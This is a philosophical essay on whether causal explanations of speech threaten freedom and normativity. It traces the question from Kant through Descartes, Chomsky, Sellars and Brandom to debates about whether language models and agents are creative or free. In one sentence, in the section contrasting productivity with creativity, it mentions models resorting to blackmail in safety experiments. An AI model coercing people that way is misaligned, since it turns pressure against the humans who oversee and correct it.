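# Causes, Norms and Freedom in Language Use, and What They Mean for Machines

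## Two questions about any sentence: what caused it, and was it right

When someone speaks, we can ask what caused the words and whether they were right. The causal question concerns the speaker's body, surroundings and past. The normative question concerns whether what she said is true, what entitled her to say it, and what she now has to stand by. A line of philosophers from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom in the twentieth has held that people are free because they answer to norms, and that a causal account of their speech would not take that freedom away. For a long time, animals and machines appeared in this debate mostly as contrasts to people. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a harder case because they produce fluent and often correct sentences by a process that engineers can describe step by step.

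### One sentence, four speakers

A ferryman's parrot says "The bridge is closed". It has heard the sentence on the radio through several winters of floods, and the ferryman gives it a nut each time it says it. A two-year-old repeats the sentence just after her father says it at the barrier. An adult who read the notice on the barrier this morning says it to a neighbour about to drive into town. A language model produces it in reply to a driver's typed question about the route.

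All four utterances have causes. The parrot's are the radio and the nuts, and the child's are her father's voice and a strong habit of copying. The adult's include the light from the notice, whatever it did to his nervous system, some years of schooling, and the sight of his neighbour's car keys.

The causes of the model's answer are less familiar. A program first splits the driver's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, takes the tokens so far and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The adjustable numbers are set by training in two stages. In the first, developers run the network over a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure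 repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the second, they use narrower material, such as sample answers written by people, human ratings of the network's own answers, or automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, and the procedure makes the approved kinds of answer more probable. No step in this process checks the state of the bridge unless the developers have connected the model to a traffic feed, in which case the feed's text is added to the driver's question as input.

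The second question is whether the sentence was right. If the police have shut the bridge, the sentence is true whichever of the four says it. But truth is only one way of being right. Brandom (1979), in *Freedom and Constraint by Norms*, points out that an appropriate utterance may be untrue and a true one inappropriate, as it would be if the adult announced the state of the bridge in the middle of a funeral. The four also differ in what is expected of them when someone challenges their grounds, for example by saying, "I drove across it ten minutes ago." The adult has to cite the notice or take the claim back. The father corrects the child and expects her, in time, to do the correcting herself. The ferryman may withhold the parrot's nut, but nobody asks the parrot to take anything back. The model will probably produce an apology or a defence, but it is much harder to say whether that amounts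 to taking something back.

An answer to the causal question does not settle the normative one. Suppose workers reopen the bridge at noon and forget to remove the notice. If the adult tells his neighbour at five to twelve that the bridge is closed, he is right. If he says so at five past, from the same memory and the same concern for his neighbour, he is wrong, and no examination of his nervous system would reveal the difference. We can widen the causal story to include the bridge, but it still leaves out, or at least does not make explicit, that these sounds are correct for a closed bridge and a mistake for an open one. As Brandom notes, the community could have used different sounds, so the standard comes from its practice and not from the acoustics. Naturalists about norms think that such standards are themselves complicated facts, which a good enough description of the community would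 include. Non-naturalists deny this. The point about the bridge holds either way, since even a naturalist needs a further argument to get from the causes of an utterance to its correctness.

Knowing that a sentence was right also doesn't tell us what caused it. The adult's claim may be true, and he may have excellent grounds for it, but he may have spoken only because he wanted company for the afternoon. In 1785 Kant made a similar point about conduct. He thought that even the strictest self-examination never fully reveals "the secret springs of action", so a person who has done exactly what duty required can't be certain that he acted from duty.

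A *norm* is a standard by which a performance is correct or incorrect, whatever actually happens. In Kant's example, sincerity would be required of every friend even if there had never been a sincere one. A *reason*, in the sense used here, is a consideration that counts for or against a claim or an action, such as a speaker might give when asked "Why do you say so?" English also uses the word for causes. Rust may be the reason a bridge collapsed, but it did not justify the collapse. In *Heroism and Magnanimity*, Brandom distinguishes rational beings by their responsibility for their judgments: others assess their right to a judgment by the reasons there are for it. Sellars calls the order in which claims justify one another "the space of reasons".

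### Determinism, and what it might threaten

An event is *causally determined* if earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, guarantee that it happens. Determinism is the thesis that every event is causally determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from two ideas that people confuse with it. Fatalism is the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, for instance because the gods will it. Predictability concerns what someone could work out in advance, and a deterministic world may be impossible for anyone inside it to predict, because tiny differences in starting conditions can grow into large ones. There is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out.

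The same entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer. The nearby causes (the game is on, he feels thirsty, he enjoyed this last Saturday) look like decent reasons for getting one. If we say instead that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that Ted gets the beer, we haven't given anything that looks like a reason. The adult at the bridge is in the same position. His reading the notice is one of the causes, and he would also mention it in his own defence, but he couldn't defend himself by citing the state of the world in 1900.

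*Incompatibilism* is the view that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. *Compatibilism* is the view that people could have free will even if determinism is true. Both views leave open whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) describes the dispute as one over the relevance of determinism to free will. The encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, but if determinism is true, the actual past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so nobody acts freely. The second is that a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her action, which means that something necessary for it begins with her. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for everything she does existed before she was born, so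 nothing begins with her in that sense.

Some earlier compatibilists replied to the argument about alternatives that "he could have kept quiet" only means "he would have kept quiet if he had wanted to", which can be true in a deterministic world. This reply fails, as the encyclopedia shows with the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Offered a blond puppy and a black one, she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she was unable to because she could not have wanted to. Many later compatibilists instead deny that freedom or responsibility requires alternatives at all. In response to the argument about sources, they rarely dispute that determinism rules out ultimate sources, but they deny that freedom requires one.

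The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of a driver who turns left, then right, with no roadblock or traffic to stop her. She has *negative freedom*, the absence of obstacles. But she is turning because she craves cigarettes and must reach the shop before it closes, even though she will miss a train she cares about. She therefore lacks *positive freedom*, which is control over what one does in light of what one thinks one ought to do. The distinction goes back at least to Kant and is usually applied to politics, where the obstacles are mostly other people. Brandom applies it to causes. In his version, negative freedom is freedom *from* external causal constraint, and positive freedom is freedom *to* do something, which has to consist in more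 than a lack of causes.

His example of the negative kind on its own is the radioactive decay of an atomic nucleus. No outside cause makes the nucleus decay when it does, and nobody thinks it free in any sense worth caring about. A language model normally draws tokens using numbers that a program computes from a starting value, so the same starting value will give the same sentence again, barring small differences in the machine's arithmetic. Developers could connect the draw to a decaying atom instead. If physicists are right about atoms, the past would then not determine the sentence about the bridge. But the model would be no better able to answer for the sentence, so randomness cannot be the source of whatever freedom speakers have.

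### Kant: acting according to laws, and according to the conception of laws

Kant's account of the positive kind starts from a distinction he drew in 1785. Everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act "according to the conception of laws", that is, on principles. Kant calls this capacity a will. *Normative Binding*, which sets out Brandom's version of Kant, says that a planet moves in accordance with the laws of mechanics, while a person follows a rule by acting on her grasp of it. If a planet strays from its computed orbit, astronomers conclude that they had the law wrong or had overlooked some other body, but if a speaker calls an open bridge closed, the rule stands and the speaker is at fault. Kant adds that "ought" applies only where this kind of failure is possible. A perfectly good will would do the right thing of its own accord, so no imperatives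 would apply to it.

From there Kant argues to an account of freedom. The will is a kind of cause, and calling it free means, negatively, that it can act without outside causes determining it. Kant calls this definition unfruitful. But causes work by laws, so a free will that obeyed no law would be absurd. In nature, something else always sets a cause to work according to its law, so the only law left for a free will is one it gives itself. Kant calls this autonomy. He concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, which means that being free is being bound by norms one recognises as one's own.

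*Normative Binding* argues that a person can be bound by a rule and still be free, because a rule takes away my autonomy only if somebody else lays it down. It also denies that people act freely when desire for reward or fear of punishment drives them, which is relevant to the parrot's nuts.

Kant was writing about morality, but the idea applies to ordinary statements too. He held that a thinker cannot knowingly let something other than reason steer her judgments, because she would then have to credit them to an impulse. The adult at the bridge cannot sincerely say, "It's closed, though I only think so because of a bump on the head." Brandom (1999), in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, generalises this. On his reading, Kant treats both judging and acting as applying concepts, and a person who does either implicitly binds herself by a rule that determines whether she has done it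 correctly. Kant thus replaces the question of how minds differ from bodies with the question of how norms differ from facts, on this reading.

Later writers kept that half of Kant. The other half is his much bolder account of how a creature in a world of causes can be free in this way. According to *Kant on Free Will* (Pereboom, 2026), Kant was dissatisfied with David Hume's compatibilism, with Spinoza's denial of freedom, and with any view that makes nature indeterministic. He held both that human agents are the undetermined sources of their actions and that causes thoroughly determine every event in the natural world. *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars* (O'Shea, 2017) quotes his 1788 claim that, with enough insight into a man's incentives and circumstances, we could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free.

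Kant makes room for both claims by giving each person two aspects. As an object of experience, the adult at the bridge belongs to the world of sense, where everything he does has causes. As a thinker, he must also regard himself as belonging to an intelligible world, the world as it is in itself, outside the causal order we find in experience. Kant argues that the two claims don't contradict each other, because the person is determined in one respect and free in another. But he also says that we can think of this second world without being able to know anything about it, and that trying to explain how freedom is possible would overstep the bounds of reason.

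Kant's solution removes a contradiction without explaining anything. To say why the adult is answerable for his words and the parrot is not, Kant relies on a self that nobody can examine in either of them. Brandom calls the apparatus "just too mysterious to serve as an explanation of freedom". Sellars, as O'Shea reads him, thought Kant's arguments left room for a view Kant himself did not hold, on which the thinker is a living body with abilities that we describe in terms of norms. Not everyone has given up on Kant's own view. Pereboom argues that belief in Kant's undetermined freedom meets a standard of minimal credibility, though he finds Kant's practical reasons for adopting it open to dispute. Those who did give up on it still wanted to keep the contrast between the planet and the rule-follower, so they had to base it on things we can observe, such as training, correction and the practices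 of a community.

### Three questions to keep apart

The four speakers help us separate three questions that are confused in much of the later argument. One is whether talk is caused. Some philosophers have thought that ordinary conversation has no causal explanation, and that this sets people apart from parrots and machines. If they are right, they still have to explain what makes the talk correct. The lack of a cause can't be enough, since the atom's decay isn't determined by its past either.

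Whether norms govern the talk is a separate question, and the parrot and the child show why it is difficult. Both learn the sentence through other people's approval and correction. Only the child later becomes able to defend or withdraw it, and it isn't obvious what she acquires that the parrot doesn't. The second stage of a language model's training also works by approval and correction, so an account of what the child acquires should not apply to the model unintentionally.

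The argument about ultimate sources already makes a speaker's history matter to freedom, but it applies to everyone, because no one chose the conditions that produced them. A narrower worry concerns the histories of particular speakers. Suppose two speakers would now say the same things about the bridge and defend them in the same way under any questioning. One grew up among people who used the sentence to keep each other safe, and the other got its dispositions from a developer's training run. Someone who thinks only the first can mean the sentence, or be responsible for it, needs an argument that the past matters even when it makes no difference to what the speaker can do now.

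## From Descartes to Chomsky: the argument that ordinary talk has no causal explanation

The idea that conversation has no causal explanation began as a test for telling people from machines. In 1637 René Descartes asked how we could recognise a machine built to look and move exactly like a person. He accepted the mechanical philosophy, on which everything in nature works by parts pushing on other parts, and he applied it to the human body but not to talk. He thought an engineer could build a machine that utters words, even one that utters a particular word when someone touches a particular part of it. But he argued that no machine could arrange its words in ever new ways so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", as even the least intelligent people can. Descartes concluded that anyone who can do this must have an immaterial mind.

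In 1668, Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, wrote that he would accept that another body has a mind like his own if its signs had no fixed connection with the state it was in, agreed with the signs he used for his own thoughts, gave him new ideas about something he already had in mind, and formed a connected exchange with his. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) quotes the passage. The ferryman's parrot fails this test because it says that the bridge is closed whether the talk is of floods or of weddings. The adult passes easily when he tells his neighbour something new about a trip the neighbour was already planning.

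### Chomsky against Skinner

Three centuries later, the linguist Noam Chomsky used a similar observation against the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner had tried to explain speech the way he explained the behaviour of laboratory animals, by the stimuli that control it. Chomsky's 1959 review objected that Skinner could identify the controlling stimulus only after hearing the response. Someone looking at a red chair may say "red" or "chair", and Skinner can say that the chair's colour controlled the first response and its being a chair controlled the second. But a stimulus identified this way is no longer part of the physical surroundings that an experimenter could specify beforehand, so the theory doesn't predict what anyone will say.

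In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky traced the observation back to Descartes and called it the creative aspect of language use. An ordinary remark about a closed bridge is creative in this sense, which has nothing to do with art. *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science* (Asoulin, 2013) sets out the three properties that ordinary talk is supposed to have.

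It is *unbounded*. Speakers can produce and understand sentences they have never met before, and there is no limit to how many, because a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. "The notice on the barrier at the end of the bridge over the river" has no longest version. (Brandom later built this fact into his account of freedom.)

Talk is also *stimulus-free*, which means the speaker's present surroundings don't determine what she says. Asoulin gives the examples of a person who talks about elephants with none in sight and another who talks about Lorca's New York poems while looking at elephants.

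Ordinary talk is also *appropriate*, meaning that other people recognise a remark as fitting the situation and might have said something like it themselves. This is the hardest of the properties to define, and in 1975 Chomsky himself called the relation obscure. But it can't be left out, because nobody would call it conversation if a device shuffled words at random, even though the device would keep producing new strings that its surroundings didn't determine.

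Chomsky summarized the argument in 2017 by saying that people are "incited and inclined" to speak in certain ways but not compelled to, whereas a machine can be impelled but not inclined. Seeing the neighbour's car keys inclines the adult to mention the bridge, but he could still let the neighbour find out for himself.

### The argument in six steps

Put together, these observations suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows:

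1. In any situation, a speaker could say any of an unlimited number of things.
2. Neither her surroundings nor any inner state we can identify fixes which of them she says.
3. So nothing determines what she says.
4. What she says isn't random either, because other people find it appropriate.
5. Causal explanation covers only what is determined or random.
6. So ordinary talk has no causal explanation.

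Step 1 is true, but it supports the argument less than it did for Descartes, who knew of no way a finite body could produce an endless variety of sentences. In the 1930s Alan Turing and other mathematicians showed how a finite machine can have unlimited output, and Chomsky built his linguistics on the idea that speakers carry a finite system of rules that generates all their sentences. Unboundedness is therefore the only one of the three properties that Chomsky thinks a mechanism can explain. This still leaves unexplained why a speaker picks a particular sentence at a particular moment.

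Step 2 claims that neither surroundings nor inner states control what people say. The claim about surroundings is strong, and Skinner never had a good answer to it. The claim about inner states has much less support. Chomsky made it in 1988, when he described talk as apparently free from the control of "external stimuli or internal states", and Carchidi supports it by noting that nobody can list the bodily states that go with particular utterances. But suppose a chess program stores its past games and adjusts its play to them. An observer who sees only the board will find no fixed connection between positions and moves. She couldn't list the inner states that go with each move either, because countless different memories could lead to the same move. The board and the memory together still fix the move. Similarly, the adult no longer sees the notice at the barrier when he speaks to his neighbour,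 but the trace it left in his nervous system may be part of what makes him speak.

The argument reaches step 3 by concluding from our failure to identify sufficient causes that none exist. Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about prediction, but an event can be determined without being predictable. Carchidi considers this objection in a later paper, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, still under review in 2026. Carchidi's reply is that anyone who says the causes are there but too tangled to isolate, like those that move leaves in the wind, is assuming that sufficient causes exist, which is the point at issue. This is a fair reply to someone like the philosopher Georges Rey, who holds that human talk is just as compelled as the motions of any machine and needs evidence for that claim. But a critic can reject the inference to step 3 without defending Rey's view, because a tangle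 of causes would look exactly the same from outside.

Step 4 is right, because if a decaying atom picked the adult's words, he would talk gibberish. But this also counts against step 3. The adult's remark is appropriate, and not just lucky, because it depends on his circumstances. He would have said something else if there had been no notice, or if the neighbour had been on his way to bed. It is hard to see how his remark could depend on the notice and the car keys if they had no causal influence on him. Chomsky can allow for influence. In 1996 he wrote that internal states and external conditions guide what a speaker says without determining it. But then talk does have causes, which make a remark more likely without guaranteeing it. Scientists routinely work with such causes. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, though many smokers never get it.

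We call a remark "appropriate" to judge whether it was right, not to explain what caused it. Step 5 mistakenly treats "appropriate" as a third way for events to happen, alongside "determined" and "random". A pocket calculator's answers, for example, are both determined and correct. So if a remark fits the occasion, we can infer nothing about its causes except that it probably wasn't an accident.

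The argument fails, then, although its failure doesn't give anyone a causal explanation of ordinary talk.

### Chomsky's caution and McDonough's challenge

Chomsky's own position is more guarded than the six steps. He divides Descartes's problem in two. One part, which linguists can study, is the system of rules that lets people produce endlessly many sentences. The other is how people use that system from moment to moment, which Chomsky suspects will remain a mystery to us. His reason, which doesn't involve a soul, is that human beings are organisms with a particular mental make-up, which may suit them to solve some problems and not others. Carchidi notes that Chomsky calls the use of language a likely mystery, not a certain one.

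Chomsky went further in 1994, writing that we have little reason to believe that normal behaviour is caused, at least in any known sense of the word. Asoulin's more modest argument concerns whether a science of language can use such causes, if they exist. Contexts vary so much, and are tied so loosely to particular utterances, that no one could list the circumstances in which "The bridge is closed" is appropriate. On this view, linguists would be wise to study something other than the causes of utterances, even if every word we say is causally determined.

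The philosopher Richard McDonough argued in 1994 that an engineer can always sufficiently explain a machine's output by describing what goes on inside it, according to *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*. This holds even for a machine that responds to the outside world. For example, a guided missile turns to follow its target because data from the target has changed something in its circuits. People seem different to McDonough, because their intelligent behaviour doesn't appear to vary with the physical features of their surroundings.

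The bridge example illustrates what he means. The adult might have learned of the closure from a printed notice, a policeman's raised hand or a phone call. These have almost nothing physically in common, yet any of them could lead to the same remark to the neighbour. A notice with the word "open" in place of "closed" would not lead to that remark, even if it were otherwise identical. McDonough had already argued in 1993 that appealing to complicated inner states does not explain this intelligent fit between people and their context.

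McDonough was right that such an appeal is only a promise of a future explanation. In 1994 nobody could describe a mechanism that replied sensibly to whatever people chose to say to it. But failing to find an explanation doesn't show that there isn't one, so his argument was a challenge that somebody might one day meet.

### Carchidi: models are impelled and not inclined

Language models look like an attempt to meet it. The driver can ask about the bridge in a hundred ways and get a relevant reply each time, and engineers can describe how the model produced it. Carchidi denies that this is what Descartes was talking about, and he takes the three properties in turn.

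Carchidi argues that models are not stimulus-free, because their inputs and instructions control them. Given an input, a model produces a likely continuation of it. It won't stay silent or start a conversation unless somebody has instructed it to. Models are unbounded only in a weak sense. They can recombine words without limit, and researchers have found sentence structures in the output of GPT-2, an early model, that were not in its training text. But Carchidi sees no good reason to believe that models use this ability to express thoughts. Their replies are appropriate only in a functional sense, because developers have trained them on human ratings until their answers serve users' purposes.

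Carchidi doesn't think a model can improve its case by passing Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, because the machine has no choice about taking part. Chomsky adds that the Cartesians wanted to detect a real property, as litmus paper detects acid, whereas Turing wanted to replace the question whether machines think with one we can answer. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), argues the opposite, that use is what counts and that hundreds of millions of people a week can't all be mistaking parroting for competent language. But Lupyan takes "use" to mean how well the sentences serve their purpose, while Carchidi takes it to mean how the speaker is related to her situation when she produces them.

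The later paper describes this as a contrast between *productivity*, the power to make new structures out of given elements, and *creativity*, the free and fitting use of that power. Carchidi applies the contrast to an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Although he accepts that the disproof is new and correct, he calls the model productive but unfree, because its successful run depended on its input in the same way a failed run would have. He says this would hold even if the model understood that its proof was right. Likewise, he argues that models that resort to blackmail in safety experiments are malfunctioning by human standards and show no inclination of their own.

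Carchidi's argument applies different tests to people and models. It counts people as stimulus-free because we can't predict from their surroundings *what* they will say, but it denies that models are, mainly because they will say *something* when prompted. The model does rather well on the test he applies to people. Someone who knows only the driver's question can't tell whether the model will reply with a detour, a warning that the information may be out of date, or a question about the size of the vehicle. To work that out, she would need to know the model's inner state, meaning the network's numbers and the random draws. If the need to look inside the model doesn't show that its words are uncaused, the same need doesn't show that the neighbour's words are uncaused.

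Carchidi could answer that we know the causal account of a model's inner workings is complete, but don't know this about people. That is true, but the difference is in what engineers and neuroscientists have been able to find out so far.

His point about functional appropriateness also applies more widely than he intends. Parents shape a two-year-old's replies to suit other people's purposes too. If the child ends up with something the model lacks, being shaped by others can't explain the difference.

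Carchidi wrote in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, a June 2026 post, that language models motivate old questions about the mind without answering them. But they also provide a counterexample to the inference that if a speaker's surroundings don't determine what she says, nothing does. Their behaviour is endlessly varied, people mostly find it fitting, and nobody can infer it from the immediate situation, yet it is produced through states that engineers can copy and run again. The counterexample holds even if one denies that this behaviour is creative or that it is language.

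### The case that models explain this creativity

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that linguists can learn from language models without giving up their own theories. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in July 2026 with 25 replies. In one reply, Sripada and colleagues go further and call language models the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use. They argue against Chomsky's pessimism about explaining that creativity.

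The reply proposes four mechanisms, two of which bear directly on Descartes's puzzle. The first is generating text one token at a time. Choosing a whole reply from all possible replies would be infeasible, but making many small predictions is manageable and can produce sentences nobody has produced before. The second is reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses ratings and checks of a model's answers. Sripada and colleagues think this is how replies come to suit the goals of a situation. They add that the ability appears only at very large scale. Earlier dialogue systems, built by hand for narrow subjects, fell so far short of people that talk of a mystery seemed reasonable. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about rule-based systems, which coped with well-defined problems but not with the way natural language varies with context.

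This partly meets McDonough's challenge, since it shows that a mechanism can produce fitting replies in open conversation. Sripada and colleagues grant that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests, and that the most impressive ones learn from internet-scale text, but they regard these as problems for research.

It is harder to tell whether people do it in anything like this way. Futrell and Mahowald report that other commentators warned that two systems may behave alike through quite different processes. One reply, by Bunzeck and colleagues, describes a case in which the behaviour differs too. Finnish and Polish children master the verb forms for "I" earlier than those for "you", although they hear the "you" forms very often. A computational model given the same task followed the frequencies and learned "you" first. The children apparently had a use for talking about themselves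 that the statistics of what they heard don't explain. One might call that an inclination, but it might also be an inner cause.

### What evidence would separate the two views

A claim like that of Sripada and colleagues requires the kind of evidence Millière describes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), namely tests showing that the processes inside the model reflect real causal dependencies in the thing it models. For conversation, researchers could begin by altering one internal feature of a model and checking whether its reply changes from one fitting remark to another. They could then look for a matching feature in brain recordings of people chatting freely, and test whether it predicts what a person is about to say better than the conversation so far does. The case would be strong if altering that feature in a person also changed the remark to another fitting one.

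Results of this kind would be evidence against Chomsky's suspicion, especially if predictions kept improving as the measurements did. If predictions stayed poor however good the measurements became, that would support his suspicion but not prove it, because random noise in the brain would also keep predictions poor, and noise is not what people mean by an inclination.

Carchidi's claim about models is harder to test, because no sentence a model produces could count against it by itself. He acknowledged in 2024 that looking for Cartesian creativity in a machine is nearly self-defeating as long as people set up the situation and supply the prompts. But he could imagine a machine that acted without such help, so it makes sense to ask how close today's systems come.

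### Long runs with few prompts

An *agent*, in the engineers' sense, is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, gathers information about a programming task, makes changes, checks the results and repeats these steps until it has finished. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that this setup extends a model's productivity but changes nothing else. Carchidi reviews a published catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds that the agent serves identifiable human goals in every one. He says the input still accounts for an agent's action even when the action comes long afterward.

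Carchidi says the same about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents posted more than 120,000 times within days, and some of the posts discussed trade unions or a religion the agents had made up. But people had registered the agents and told them what to post about, and a timer kept prompting them to return. He thinks starting an agent at random wouldn't help either, because its actions would still have to be intentional and appropriate.

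Carchidi is right about the timer and about randomness, but over a long run, an agent's own earlier output and the results of its actions make up more and more of the text it reads. After a month, two copies that started from the same instruction could give different but sensible replies to the same new message. Those replies would be stimulus-free in the same sense as the remarks of the person talking about Lorca among the elephants. To deny this, Carchidi has to treat a month-old instruction as the stimulus that controls today's sentence, which is close to what Chomsky objected to in Skinner. He can reply that the instruction, unlike Skinner's stimuli, was on record before the sentence appeared. But we can't tell from the record which sentence to expect. And if causes that remote count as compulsion for the agent, then the adult's schooling should count as compulsion for him.

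So freedom from present stimuli comes in degrees, and an agent can have a good deal of it but gains only a little from it. Its sentences still have causes, and a month without a prompt doesn't make them more fitting or correct. Whether they are fitting or correct depends on a standard, and so far other people apply that standard to the agent's words. They also apply it to the two-year-old's words. She may later learn to apply it herself, but not by talking without causes.

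## Sellars, 1949 to 1974: how trained behaviour can follow a rule

The two-year-old at the barrier says "The bridge is closed" because her father says it and likes to hear her say it. One day she may say it because it is the right thing to say. Wilfrid Sellars worked for twenty-five years on what this change consists in. It can't be that she breaks free of her training, because her words will still have causes.

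Sellars's *Language, Rules and Behavior* (1949) starts with a dog whose trainer has taught it to sit up when he snaps his fingers. The dog *conforms* to a rule, since the generalisation "This dog sits up when I snap my fingers" is true of it, but we would hardly say that it acts *on* the rule. A woman who tells the truth because one ought to tell the truth does act on a rule, and Sellars thinks the rule must somehow be at work inside her. Otherwise it would merely be a generalisation about her behaviour, as the laws of mechanics are about a planet's motion.

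Sellars offered a picture of how trained behaviour might follow a rule. The rule "One ought to tell the truth" has at its core the generalisation "People always say what they believe", which is false. Someone who has adopted the rule carries the generalisation in her body, where it tends to inhibit behaviour that would falsify it. Sellars admitted that this was a metaphor and hoped psychologists would one day replace it.

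Sellars called behaviour like the dog's *tied*, because the environment sets it off. He called talk and thought under rules *free*, "by which, of course, I do not mean uncaused". Unlike the Cartesians, he did not want to put such talk beyond explanation. He was prepared to believe that the laws of animal learning, if anyone found them, would explain even a mathematician's work on many-dimensional geometries. A child learns to respond to the noise "blue" much as a dog learns to respond to "bone". The noise becomes a word when it also has a place in a system of words connected by rules. It is hard to see how a child who has only habits could get into that system.

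### Learning a rule by way of another rule

Sellars argued that a learner can't acquire her first word for red by being taught a rule and obeying it. Some empiricists of the 1940s held that rules of this kind connect words with experience, for instance "When I have such and such an experience, I am to say 'I see red'". Sellars replied that nobody can obey this rule without already being able to tell when she is seeing red. The same empiricists held that people recognise things only by means of symbols, so on their view she would already need the word "red" or a synonym, and the rule could only give her another.

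In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) Sellars turned this into a general argument that learning a language cannot be learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, rather than merely conform to it, a person must understand the rule and act as she does because of it. A rule for using "red" is a sentence about the word "red", so it belongs to a language for talking about words, which logicians call a metalanguage. The child must therefore know the metalanguage before she can learn to use "red". If learning the metalanguage also means learning to obey its rules, she must first know the language in which those rules are stated, and so on, so she could never begin. Even if the metalanguage for English is part of English, the problem remains, because she would have to know English before she could learn it.

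Sellars had already addressed a version of this worry in a 1949 footnote. He remarked first that higher rules largely repeat lower ones (a rule for naming the name of a name is much like a rule for naming a name), so nobody has to learn infinitely many different rules. His second remark was that the regress would be vicious only if each piece of rule-governed behaviour needed its own inner event of formulating the rule. These remarks help describe a competent adult, but they don't explain how a child acquires her first rule.

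Brandom later called the view that norms are always explicit rules *regulism*. (Sellars used "regulist" differently in 1949, for his own view that the rules of a language explain words such as "must".) Brandom's argument against regulism comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and concerns applying rules, not learning them. Suppose the father gives the child a coloured card and tells her to say "red" of whatever matches it. She might match things to the card by their shape. He could add a second rule about how to use the card, but she could misapply that one too. If every correct application needed a further rule to make it correct, no application would ever be correct. So there must be a way to apply a rule correctly without following another rule.

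### When a rule is only a regularity

The natural way to stop the regress is to drop the requirement that the child understand anything. On this view, which Brandom calls *regularism*, learning a language just means coming to behave regularly, and the rules are the regularities. But this makes it hard to see how anyone could make a mistake. Suppose the child calls tomatoes, fire engines and strawberries "red", and on Tuesday she also calls an orange "red". If her rule is whatever regularity her behaviour shows, that regularity includes calling Tuesday's orange "red". To say she was mistaken, we have to pick a different regularity, one that she broke, and we can't justify that choice from what she said alone.

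Saul Kripke gave the best-known form of this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57, works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this is a mistake, because by "plus" she may always have meant *quus*, an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that accords with her past use is 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum she has done. More sums wouldn't help, because any finite record contains a largest number, and the sceptic can define another quus that departs from addition just beyond it. So a finite record of calculations fits infinitely many rules that give different answers to new sums.

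She may protest that by "adding" she meant counting two heaps together. But her record with the word "count" is also finite, so the sceptic can treat it the same way. Or she may appeal to her dispositions: she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her. Kripke replies that some people are disposed to forget to carry, and we say that they add badly, not that they are good at some other operation. What people would say includes their errors, so it can't by itself settle what they ought to say. The whole community's record is larger, but it is also finite and includes the community's mistakes.

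### The bee's dance and the father's reasoning

In 1954 Sellars argued that behaviour can occur *because* it belongs to a pattern, even though the creature has no idea of the pattern. In his view, the regulist and the regularist had both overlooked this possibility. The regress argument excludes it by assuming that a creature either has the rule in mind or merely happens to conform to it.

Sellars's example was the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found flowers returns to the hive and performs a series of turns and wiggles, from which other bees get the direction and distance of the food. Each wiggle makes sense only as part of the whole dance, and it occurs because of the dance's pattern. This "because" is ordinary cause and effect and involves no intention. Bees whose wiggles fitted the pattern helped to feed their hives, better-fed hives left more descendants, and the descendants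 inherited the tendency to wiggle in that way. It would be odd to say that the wiggles form a dance by luck, or that the bee intends to perform the dance and makes each wiggle as a step towards it.

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls such behaviour *pattern-governed*. It shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to behave in accordance with the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. For the bee that something was natural selection. For the child it is her father. And he, unlike natural selection, can think about the pattern he wants. Sellars sets out the trainers' reasoning roughly as follows: learners ought to show such and such a pattern of behaviour, so we ought to do this and that, because it is likely to get them to show it. (Developers who rate a language model's answers could reason in the same form.)

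This reasoning involves two kinds of "ought". An *ought-to-do* is a rule about what an agent should do, and the agent has to understand it to obey it. An *ought-to-be* is a rule about how something should be, whether or not that thing understands anything. The barrier at the bridge ought to be down whenever the bridge is closed. The barrier can't obey this rule, but the bridge-keeper can make sure the barrier satisfies it, and the rule implies that he ought to. *Language as thought and as communication* (Sellars 1969) also calls oughts-to-do rules of action and oughts-to-be rules of criticism. Oughts-to-be apply to people too. In Sellars's example, a person ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, even though nobody can feel sorrow on purpose.

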